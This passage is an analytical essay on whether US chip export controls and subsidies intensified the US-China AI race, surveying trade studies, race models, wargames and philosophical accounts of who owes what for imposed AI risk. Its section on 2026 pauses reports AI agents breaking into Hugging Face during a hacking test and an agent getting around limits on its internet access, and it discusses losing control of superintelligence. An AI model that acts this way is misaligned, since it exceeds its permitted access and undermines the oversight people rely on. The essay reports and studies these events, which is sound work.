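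Those numbers come from only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, because the others lacked enough financial data. The researchers also required at least three years of data after the sanctions, which leaves out any company that quickly collapsed. They measured the size of companies, not how much the companies invented.

Huawei's R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, Hayakawa and Yang report, even though sanctions damaged its sales and profits. But its R&D spending had grown faster before the sanctions, from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, so Huawei might have spent as much without them. Its case therefore doesn't prove that sanctions backfire, although people often cite it as proof.

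### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the policies do. The 2007 rule took away certain products but left firms free to work with Americans on other things. The Entity List took away partners as well as products, and the firms that lost American partners were the ones whose patents fell. A firm may plausibly invent more after losing a component and less after losing a research partner.

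The findings also depend on whether researchers study the company that lost its supplies or the Chinese companies that could replace its suppliers. The studies agree more about the replacements than their headline results suggest. Liu and colleagues found more patents among domestic suppliers of restricted products. Cao and colleagues found that patents fell among the sanctioned companies but rose modestly in fields whose technology the sanctioned fields had relied on. Chinese chipmakers are in the same position as the domestic suppliers, since they gain customers when Nvidia loses them. These findings are probably the strongest support for the claim that controls encourage China to build its own industry.

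The length of a study also affects what it finds. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the 2007 rule and saw the response grow, whereas Hayakawa and Yang stopped after one year. But Albertson and colleagues found that revenue losses also grew over five years, so a longer study wouldn't necessarily support the critics. More patents also don't guarantee better products, because a company can file a patent on a chip that it can't manufacture or can't manufacture cheaply.

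None of these studies tests the nationwide chip controls of 2022, but trade figures come closer to doing so. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's research service, examines American measures that restricted all exports of particular chip-related products to China. US chip exports fell, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. These changes could mean that Chinese companies were rushing to build their own factories, or only that they were stockpiling machines they feared they couldn't buy later.

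### Whether controls pushed China towards open models

The controls may also have changed the kind of AI that Chinese developers build. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A Chinese firm that might lose access to foreign chips or services has good reason to want one, because it can adapt the model to its own hardware.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make so they can work on it themselves. They examined the weeks around the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

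Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the China-associated group, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the US-associated group, or about one for every 83. The gap was widest around the export rules that directly cut access to advanced chips, as one would expect if the controls caused it.

Still, the researchers call this an association, and there are good reasons not to call it an effect. They guessed where developers were from the time of day and counted forks made during 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese, a window so wide that it must include many developers in other countries.

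DeepSeek's release of its V3 model could also explain the rise. It came on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after the December rule, and would have attracted Chinese developers whatever the US government did. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese programming, but not the effect of excitement about a new AI model.

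The Chinese government had also encouraged open-source software before the chip controls. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of national digital strategy. The controls may well have made this existing policy more attractive.

### Why more Chinese chips need not mean a faster AI race

Even if the controls helped Chinese chipmakers, they may have slowed Chinese AI developers. Suppose that without controls China would import chips with 100 units of computing power a year and make another 5 units itself. With controls, it imports 40 and makes 20. Its chipmakers produce four times as much as they would have, but its AI developers get 60 units instead of 105.

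If Chinese chip factories improve enough, China might eventually have more computing power than it would have had by buying from Nvidia. The controls would then have slowed Chinese AI for some years and sped it up afterwards. A critic who says that the controls accelerated the race should therefore say which years they mean.

Chinese developers narrowed the performance gap with American ones while the controls were in force, as Abiri reported. That doesn't show that the controls helped them, since they might have closed the gap sooner with more chips. Jin and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained V3 and its best-known model, R1, on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's success is therefore partly evidence of a loophole in the controls, though it also shows how much a company could do with chips that Washington had meant to be inferior.

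A race in the relevant sense also requires someone to take more risk out of fear of a rival. A Chinese developer with too few chips might skip safety tests to save computing power, or might give up on reaching the frontier. We can't tell which by counting patents or chips. How controls affect the danger also depends on how they change the American lead and the hostility between the two governments.

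### When China might have done it anyway

Washington's obvious reply to the charge that it drove China to build its own chips is that China would have done so anyway. The usual way to assess such a reply is the but-for test, under which an act is not a cause if the outcome would have happened without it.

The effect attributed to the American controls depends on whether one considers the existence of China's chip industry or its size. China would almost certainly have had a chip industry without the controls, because it had been building one since 2014, but the industry might not have been as large by 2026. If China makes 20 units of computing power a year and would have made 12 without the controls, the controls caused the extra 8, and it is fair to blame Washington only for those.

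The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company will build a chip factory if it receives 100 orders. Private firms that can no longer buy from Nvidia because of the controls place 100 orders. At the same time, Beijing tells state agencies to buy Chinese chips, and they place another 100. The company would still have built the factory with only the controls or only Beijing's instruction. The but-for test therefore implies that neither caused the company to build it, which can't be right.

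The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test for such cases in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the example, the private orders and the company's money, land and engineers were together enough to produce the factory. Without the private orders, the rest of that set isn't enough. The controls that led to those orders were therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was Beijing's instruction.

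Wright's test also works when no single contribution would have been enough. Suppose three groups of buyers place 60 orders each. Any two groups are sufficient, so the factory doesn't depend on any one of them, and none is a cause under the but-for test. Wright's test counts each group as a cause because each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair.

Only conditions that were actually present can belong to the set. If Beijing planned to tell state agencies to buy Chinese chips but never did because the controls came first, that plan did not cause the factory. To escape responsibility, Washington therefore has to point to something China did.

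The Congressional Research Service reports that after Washington approved Nvidia's H20 chip for sale in 2025, Beijing raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Beijing was discouraging purchases that Washington was willing to allow. But it may have done so partly because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, some of the effects of Beijing's pressure trace back to Washington's controls.

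Wright's test is easy for critics to meet. If a factory needs 100 orders to be built and 200 buyers each place one, the test counts every buyer as a cause, because any buyer's order can complete a set of exactly 100. The test can therefore show that an act contributed, but not that it contributed much. American controls probably count as a cause of the growth of China's chip industry under this test, given how suppliers responded to earlier restrictions. It is still unknown whether that industry is much larger than it would have been without the controls, and there is even less evidence that they have sped up Chinese AI.

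## Estimating how much danger a policy added

A policy can bring powerful AI sooner, make it more likely to cause a disaster, or both. Suppose a dangerous AI system would arrive in 2036 without a subsidy and in 2034 with one, and that without the subsidy it would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is still 20% with the subsidy, the subsidy has only brought the same risk forward by two years. If the chance rises to 25%, the subsidy has also added five percentage points of risk, which a critic would have to estimate separately.

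Rendall and colleagues describe two ways a race can make AI more dangerous. It leaves less time for research on keeping AI under control, and it draws money and people away from that research. The lost time would matter even if every developer stayed as careful as before.

Race models can also treat speed and danger separately. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers need a certain number of rounds of work to reach their goal, and those that ignore safety procedures get through the work faster. Government funding for basic research might reduce the number of rounds for everyone, while funding for quicker safety tests would reduce the advantage of skipping them.

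### How the lead and the cost of losing determine the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner at 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

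Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity", which measures how bad it is to lose. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability *L*, its safety *s* and the enmity *e*. The other team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *L*, because it has to make up the leader's advantage by cutting precautions. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − *L*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. The leader can add precautions only until these two payoffs are equal:

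*s* − *L* = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = *L* / *e*

The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8. The other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, but it expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from letting the leader win, so it has nothing to gain from the cut.

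Here is how export controls could change the danger in this model. All the numbers are invented.

| Effect of the controls | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| They lengthen the lead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| They lengthen the lead and raise enmity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| They backfire and shorten the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

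Controls that raise both the lead and enmity make a disaster less likely only if the lead grows by a larger proportion. For example, if the lead grows by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.5, and enmity also grows by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625, the chance of disaster stays at 20%.

If two governments each subsidise their own team, and each subsidy adds 0.2 to that team's capability, the lead is still 0.4 and the chance of disaster is still 20%. AI would presumably arrive sooner, but the model doesn't include time, so it can't show how much sooner.

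Equal subsidies may not produce equal gains, however. If the teams start with capabilities of 1 and 0.6 and each subsidy raises capability by a quarter, they end up with 1.25 and 0.75. The lead grows from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster in the model falls to zero. Such subsidies could still be dangerous, because the model assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. People may not yet know how to do that, and if AI arrives earlier, they will have less time to find out.

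A subsidy adds more danger if it brings in new competitors. Suppose that enmity is 1, that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that every team knows every team's capability. The average chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, it falls to 50% if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be dangerous.

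### What later models change

The conclusion about information depends on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use a model in which luck also affects who wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless a small lead makes victory almost certain. A policy that makes AI programmes more secretive would therefore usually add danger in this model, although it could reduce danger in the earlier one.

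A longer lead isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the one behind has a decent chance of winning, it deploys a version it doesn't fully understand. In that case, catching up would make it more careful.

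This is a serious problem for the argument that export controls make the world safer by lengthening the American lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the rival gives up when the lead is long, but in this model a long lead can make the rival desperate. Controls might still help if they left China too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile, but controls that left it only somewhat behind could be worse than having no controls.

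Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can increase the danger, because a state that would have held back a dangerous weapon may deploy it once the risk falls a little. A government therefore can't assume that its spending on safety research cancels out the danger from its race policies. On enmity, Stafford and colleagues' results are much closer to those of Armstrong and colleagues. In both models, greater enmity either adds danger or makes no difference.

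*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that equal subsidies can also change the danger. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. Anything that makes computing cheaper for all of them lets them buy more for both purposes. Trump's permitting order is such a policy for American developers if it lowers the cost of data centres.

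Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. A developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, or 4 to 1 odds of avoiding one. It then doubles the computing power it uses for each. If every 1% gain in performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by about 2%, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1 despite the added safety work, and the chance of disaster rises to 26%. If every 1% gain cuts the odds by only 0.5%, the added safety work more than compensates, so the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to 17%. Cheaper computing therefore adds danger when performance gains lower the odds of avoiding disaster by more than the added safety work raises them.

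Jensen and colleagues also consider a subsidy for just one developer. If it is large enough, rivals can't compete, and the developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may instead reduce safety, because the developer still has to race. Even helping the developer that is somewhat more worried about safety can backfire if its rival takes more risks to keep up.

The researchers tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them. They admit there is much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. So nobody yet knows whether cheaper chips are in the safe or the dangerous range.

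All these models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but each unsafe choice added to the risk that player faced, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all helped explain unsafe choices, so appetite for risk wasn't the only explanation. This gives some support to the idea that rivalry itself makes people careless. But the participants risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

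### Playing out the race

Formal models mostly leave out espionage, elections and broken promises. The tabletop game Intelligence Rising allows for all three. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and the AI research it will pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams may keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by comparing the teams' budgets and their military, diplomatic and cyber power. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, whether it is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

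In the games, when companies made all their research public, they almost always ended up racing. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. Countries that were losing often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, but they found it hard to trust each other and some cheated.

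In the games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable. Export controls could therefore delay AI while adding danger. But players usually caused these disruptions through conflict over Taiwan, which is far more drastic than a licensing rule.

The games are weak evidence about how much danger a real policy adds. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that didn't act early, and unsurprisingly, companies usually did. In at least 25 sessions, most players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Nobody ran matched sessions with and without a particular policy. Randomly assigning 20 games to include chip controls and 20 to exclude them would give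 much better evidence, though only about how players behave.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions used to argue for a race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid of racing.

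A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI project has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. It might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It might also hold back if it didn't know about the project, though a project of that size would be hard to hide. If it held back because it expected to win the race itself, the race would be too close for anyone to spend much time on safety.

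Winning the race would also be dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could kill its makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve very quickly to give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, they could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman show how distrust can still start a race. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it thought there was only a 5% chance that China would build one, it would do better to hold back. A policy that raised this estimate from 5% to 20% would therefore lead a cautious government to race.

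How much a government must trust its rival before holding back depends on what it stands to lose. In this illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, instead of the 3 in the earlier trust dilemma, and the other payoffs are the same. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above about 11%, compared with 50% in the earlier dilemma. A speech that lowered this chance from 60% to 40% would start a race under the earlier payoffs but not under these.

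The weakest point in the argument is the assumption of a decisive military advantage. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, a country that comes second may be able to keep up, and it would have less reason to race or attack. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from an attempt to keep a general technological lead, so their argument doesn't by itself count against chip subsidies or export controls. They also cite Intelligence Rising when they argue that a losing country might attack, so the paper and the games aren't independent evidence for that danger.

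### When OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while competing fiercely with each other. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

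These pauses fit the models better than it might seem, though they are hard to square with the claim that competition makes caution impossible. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster hurts the team that causes it, and a team with a comfortable lead has room to take precautions. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers may also face lawsuits and lose customers, which gives it its own reasons to stop. And a pause of a few weeks does a company much less harm than losing the race. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model on 3 September, AFP reported, less than a week after it restarted its largest run.

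The companies' public statements fit a trust dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI. Such statements are easy to make, though, when the slowdown depends on everyone else joining in.

The pauses also weaken the case for blaming governments alone, because they show that the companies had some freedom to slow down. Competition may still have been harmful, since the companies paused only after something had gone wrong. A better test would be whether companies pause for longer when their closest rival is further behind, but two companies in one year are too few to tell.

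### What the numbers can support

The models can't support a claim that Washington's policies caused, say, 30% of the danger from AI. Nobody can measure the American lead as 0.4 or the enmity between the two countries as 0.5, because these quantities have no units outside the model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers in their payoff tables, beyond the order in which they rank the outcomes. But that order doesn't determine how much trust is needed to prevent a race, since *The Manhattan Trap* ranks the outcomes in the same way as the earlier example and gets a very different threshold.

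Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle how much of the added danger came from each policy. Suppose again that the lead is 0.4, enmity is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 20%. Hostile speeches that raise enmity to 1 would, on their own, raise the chance to 60%. So would poor security that lets the rival steal research and cuts the lead to 0.2. Together they would raise it to 80%. Whichever policy we count first adds 40 points and the other adds only 20, so each policy's share depends on the order in which we count them.

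We can still say that both policies made a disaster more likely. The models are useful for showing the direction of an effect and when it holds. For example, if the leader is still cutting corners and a longer lead doesn't make its rival desperate, controls add danger when they raise enmity proportionally more than they lengthen the lead. A critic using that claim against Washington would need to know how much the controls changed what Beijing fears from an American victory, which studies of Chinese companies' patents and revenues don't measure.

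## Deciding why a government owes anything, and how much

Even if a critic could show that American policies raised the chance of an AI disaster by one percentage point, they would still have to explain why the United States therefore owes other countries anything. Philosophers have proposed several reasons, mostly in debates about global poverty and climate change.

### Fault

The most familiar reason a government might owe something is that it did wrong. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) calls this the liability model, under which an agent is to blame for a harm it caused voluntarily and with adequate knowledge of the situation. The philosopher David Miller (2008) adds in *Global Justice and Climate Change* that an agent that didn't know is still to blame if it should have known.

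What a government should have known depends on when it acted. Miller reports that most commentators think the link between emissions and warming was overwhelmingly probable by the mid-1980s, and he doesn't blame countries for what they emitted before then. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous, so American officials should have known this by 2025. The Biden administration is easier to excuse for its chip controls of October 2022, because the model in which a longer lead can make a rival desperate came out only that year, as a preliminary paper.

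Experts disagree about nearly every effect of AI policy, so under a fault standard a government can usually say that it acted on a reasonable view. The standard may also reward governments that avoid learning about the risks, although avoiding evidence can itself be a fault. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, developers no longer had to share their safety test results with the government. If those results would have revealed a danger, his administration can't easily plead ignorance.

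Fault also affects how much a government owes. In *Distributing Responsibility*, Tadros (2020) describes a widespread view that the compensation we can fairly demand from someone varies with their responsibility for the harm. On this view, a government that knowingly risked harm owes more than one that made an honest mistake.

### Contribution without fault

A government may owe something even if it did nothing wrong. Miller imagines a polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. If the waste turns out to have done lasting damage, the polluter should repair the damage or pay compensation. Miller allows for exceptions when the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or when the process that produced the waste greatly benefited the wider community. The US government could appeal to both exceptions, because its permits endanger people only through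 what companies later do, and AI may help to cure diseases.

The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), explain why an innocent contributor to harm owes more than a bystander. The contributor "gives rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine without the contributor. In his review of the book, Pavlakos gives the example of someone who flips a light switch and starts a fire next door because a storm had damaged the wiring. This person wasn't careless but was still involved in causing the fire.

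Barry and Øverland distinguish between doing, enabling and allowing harm. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a man trapped on a slope. Someone who pushed it has done harm. Someone who drove away a parked car that would have stopped it has enabled harm. Someone who could have blocked it but didn't bother has allowed harm. Other things being equal, doing harm creates the heaviest duties and allowing it the lightest.

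Most policies that accelerate AI would count as enabling harm rather than merely allowing it. A permit gives a company the means to build a dangerous system, and repealing a testing rule removes a barrier to building one. But Congress's failure to pass a safety law looks more like allowing harm. This is awkward for critics, because the best evidence that policy made AI more dangerous is about that failure.

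Still, only a government can make all the companies on its territory follow the same rule, so its failure to act is more like a lifeguard's than a bystander's. Barry and Øverland also argue that people who repeatedly fail to help come to owe much more than they did at first.

As the chip factory example showed, a policy can be one of the causes of the race even if, as Washington might reply, the race would have happened anyway. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, argues that such a contributor can owe compensation too. In his example, ten people separately dump waste in a river and fatally poison a woman, although the waste from any five would have killed her. Barry thinks that each of the ten owes compensation, since otherwise they could all avoid paying just because more of them polluted than it took to kill her.

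Barry concedes that the reason not to contribute to harm is weaker for someone who makes no difference. Such a person might be justified in dumping waste to save two other lives. But Barry also thinks that people can owe compensation for justified acts. The US government could therefore have a good reason for racing and still owe something to those it endangered.

Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates a special duty to its victims. Another problem is that nobody can prove how much a given policy contributed. In his *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry advises affluent people who are unsure whether they contributed to severe poverty to err towards paying too much. That is good advice when overpaying would cost the rich little and underpaying would badly harm the poor, so it supports American payments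 to Bangladesh much better than American payments to China.

### Upholding a harmful system

Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the world's poor by upholding unjust international institutions when better ones are feasible. Applied to AI, his argument would cover a government that blocked a workable treaty on testing, even if it never funded a laboratory. It would also cover allies that helped block the treaty.

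Barry and Øverland reply that Pogge's idea of harm is too broad, because an unfair trade deal may leave poor people better off than no deal. They call such a deal exploitation rather than harm, since the rich take advantage of a need they didn't create. Pavlakos thinks it is wrong to compare the deal with no deal, because people who take part in a shared scheme owe each other fair terms, not just terms that are better than having no scheme.

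The objection is weaker for AI than for trade. Poor people needed money before the trade deal, but nobody was in danger from superintelligence before companies tried to build it. A government that blocks a treaty to speed up its own developers is helping to create the danger, which is closer to enabling harm than to exploitation. The argument still depends on showing that the treaty was feasible, and verifying what rivals are doing with their chips may be very hard.

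### Profiting from the race

Miller also considers people who gain from a wrong they didn't commit. Suppose my grandfather stole a picture from your grandfather and it still hangs in my hall. I'm not to blame for the theft, but I should return the picture. Miller says much the same about nations, whose people inherit burdens along with benefits.

A duty to give up gains could extend far beyond the countries that declared a race. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so both earn more when the race speeds up. The duty would also be limited, by definition, to what each country gained.

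But the picture example depends on the theft. As Miller notes, the argument fails if my grandfather took the picture to settle a debt of similar size. Selling chips isn't theft, so a critic who relies on benefit must first show that something about the race was wrong. The argument is still useful because it applies to those who profited from the wrong without committing it.

The US government could add that everyone gains from AI. Miller discusses a similar argument by John Locke, who thought that landowners did no injury to people without land if those people ended up better off overall. A farmer in Malawi who gets free medical advice from a chatbot may be better off, but only if the value of the advice outweighs the danger to her. The people who benefit from AI also may not be the people its disasters would hurt.

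### Being able to help

Sometimes the only reason to help is that you can. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that this reason can require very large sacrifices, while Barry and Øverland think it usually requires only moderate ones.

*The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) gives the example of a drowning child, whom the best swimmer on the beach seems to have the greatest duty to save. But it also quotes an objection from *Distributing responsibilities* (Miller, 2001) that capacity combines how effectively someone can help with how much of a burden helping would be. The best swimmer may have a bad heart, for example, which could make the rescue dangerous for them.

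The United States can order an inspection of OpenAI, and China can order one of DeepSeek. Switzerland can't do either, but it could easily pay for safety research. On this ground, the United States owes both action and money. China can act just as effectively on its own companies, but its people are poorer, so the same payment would be a greater burden on them.

A duty based only on the capacity to help seems unfair to careful countries, because a rich country that stayed out of the race would have to pay as much as one that joined it. The natural reply is that if someone pushes a child into deep water, whoever can save her should do so at once, and the person who pushed her in should pay for the ambulance.

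### Taking part in an unjust structure

Young developed her own model for harms that nobody can trace to particular culprits. Her example is clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, many of which used subcontractors. A factory owner who pays too little may be barely solvent, and a shopper may only want a cheap shirt. In Young's view, everyone whose actions help sustain such a system shares responsibility for changing it, even if they followed the accepted rules.

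This responsibility mostly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Young thinks the victims share it, since the workers harmed have the strongest interest in reform and know the factories best. Applied to AI, her model would give duties to the governments of chip-making countries, to investors and perhaps to users. Countries without frontier developers would also have a duty to organise and press for common rules.

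When responsibility is spread this widely, it is hard to say what anyone owes. Young admits that she does not settle how much responsibility each party bears, though she says that those with more power to change the system bear more. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the guilt of Americans as a political body for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war. A government could similarly use talk of shared responsibility to hide its own part in an AI race.

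Young would reply that she keeps the liability model alongside her own. She says governments deserve blame for failing to enforce labour standards, and that American governments have no excuse. Her model therefore wouldn't protect Congress from blame for failing to regulate AI. It is most useful for governments that did nothing wrong and might otherwise think they need not act.

### How the grounds combine

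Miller accepts several grounds for responsibility in his 2001 article. He treats each as a connection between an agent and the people who need help, and looks for the agent with the strongest connections. A thesis by Dzah lists six connections from Miller's later work: causing the harm, being to blame for it, being responsible for the results of one's decisions, benefiting, being able to help, and belonging to the same community. On Dzah's reading, Miller gives them equal weight.

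Suppose an AI system built in country A disables the hospitals in a poor country next to country B. A funded the developer and collected taxes from it. B did neither, but its engineers could reach the hospitals today. The sensible answer is for B to send its engineers, because it can help faster, and for A to pay them, because it has more connections to the harm.

In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Thom Brooks worries that if B's ability to help outweighs everything else in Miller's theory, A may owe nothing, even though A is the state that caused the harm and deserves the blame. Separating the duty to act from the duty to pay removes much of this worry. The separation also fits Miller's main concern. Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, quotes him as saying it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it.

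Iwaki (2021) uses Miller's theory to argue that affluent people have a stronger duty because they both contribute to a harmful economic system and benefit from it. The United States plausibly both contributes to the AI race and benefits from it. But if we measure both contribution and benefit by the size of a country's AI industry, we count the same fact twice.

### Whether imposing a risk is already a wrong

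No AI disaster on the scale critics fear has happened, so nobody can yet claim compensation for one, but the race may still have wronged people.

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, she never finds out and her life goes on as before, but he has clearly wronged her. Barry also thinks others may use proportionate force to stop people who are about to poison a river. That force would be hard to justify if the poisoners did nothing wrong until someone died.

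On the other hand, a careful driver puts pedestrians at some risk without wronging them. If every risk were a wrong, nobody could leave the house without wronging someone. Driving is acceptable partly because most people who face the risk also benefit from roads, and because they can vote for lower speed limits. Most countries also require drivers to carry insurance.

For a shopkeeper in Bolivia, the AI race falls somewhere between the driving case and the revolver case. Unlike the sleeping neighbour, she may benefit from AI. But she can't vote on American permits or Chinese chip subsidies, nobody has insured her, and nothing she does puts Americans or Chinese people at a comparable risk. A reckless race therefore already seems to wrong her, although a small risk taken with strong precautions might not.

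Even a small risk is serious when it threatens everyone. If a policy adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people, it adds about 8.2 million expected deaths. Roughly four in five people live outside the United States and China.

Before any disaster, a government that has imposed such a risk should mainly reduce it, warn people about it and help them prepare. It may also owe money. If Bolivia has to pay for stronger cyber defences because other countries are racing, it has lost that money even if no attack comes. A government could also insure others against the danger it adds. A 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, which gives a rough idea of the premium.

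People with no vote on the race should have some say in it, but probably not a veto. If every country could block an AI project, one hostile government could stop even the safest one. A right to see test results and a place in safety talks would be easier to defend.

### Dividing a bill of 100

Suppose a safety programme costs 100, and two leading states and the rest of the world have to divide the bill. The shares below are invented.

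| Ground | Possible measure | State A | State B | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Danger added by its policies | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Benefit | Profits and tax revenue from AI | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Capacity | Income left after basic needs | 35 | 25 | 40 |

If the three grounds count equally, A pays about 48, B pays about 25 and the rest of the world pays about 27. If contribution counts double, they pay about 51, 26 and 23. Under any weighting, A pays at least 35 and B at least 20, so A and B could agree on a first payment while still disagreeing about the weights. The weighting matters most to the rest of the world, whose share could be anywhere from 10 to 40.

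Miller proposes a different rule for climate change, called equal sacrifice. Societies where poverty is endemic are exempt, and the others bear the same cost per person, measured in economic growth forgone. Suppose A has 300 million people, B has 1.4 billion, and the other societies above the poverty line have 2.3 billion. If each person in these societies gives up the same number of dollars, A pays 7.5 percent of the total and B pays 35 percent. If each gives up the same percentage of income and A's people are much richer, A's share is much larger. Either way, the shares don't depend on who made AI more dangerous, so the rule suits a common problem better than one that two states largely created.

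One could replace the invented numbers with real shares of computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. Using those shares would assign 75% of the bill to the United States, 15% to China and 10% to everyone else.

These shares are uncertain. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative. If it included 20% of American capacity but only 10% of everyone else's, the true shares would be 60% for the United States, 24% for China and 16% for the rest. A computer's location also may not show who uses it, because a company in Paris can rent computers in Texas. The figures are also more than a year old, and the performance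 of the leading AI supercomputer has doubled every nine months.

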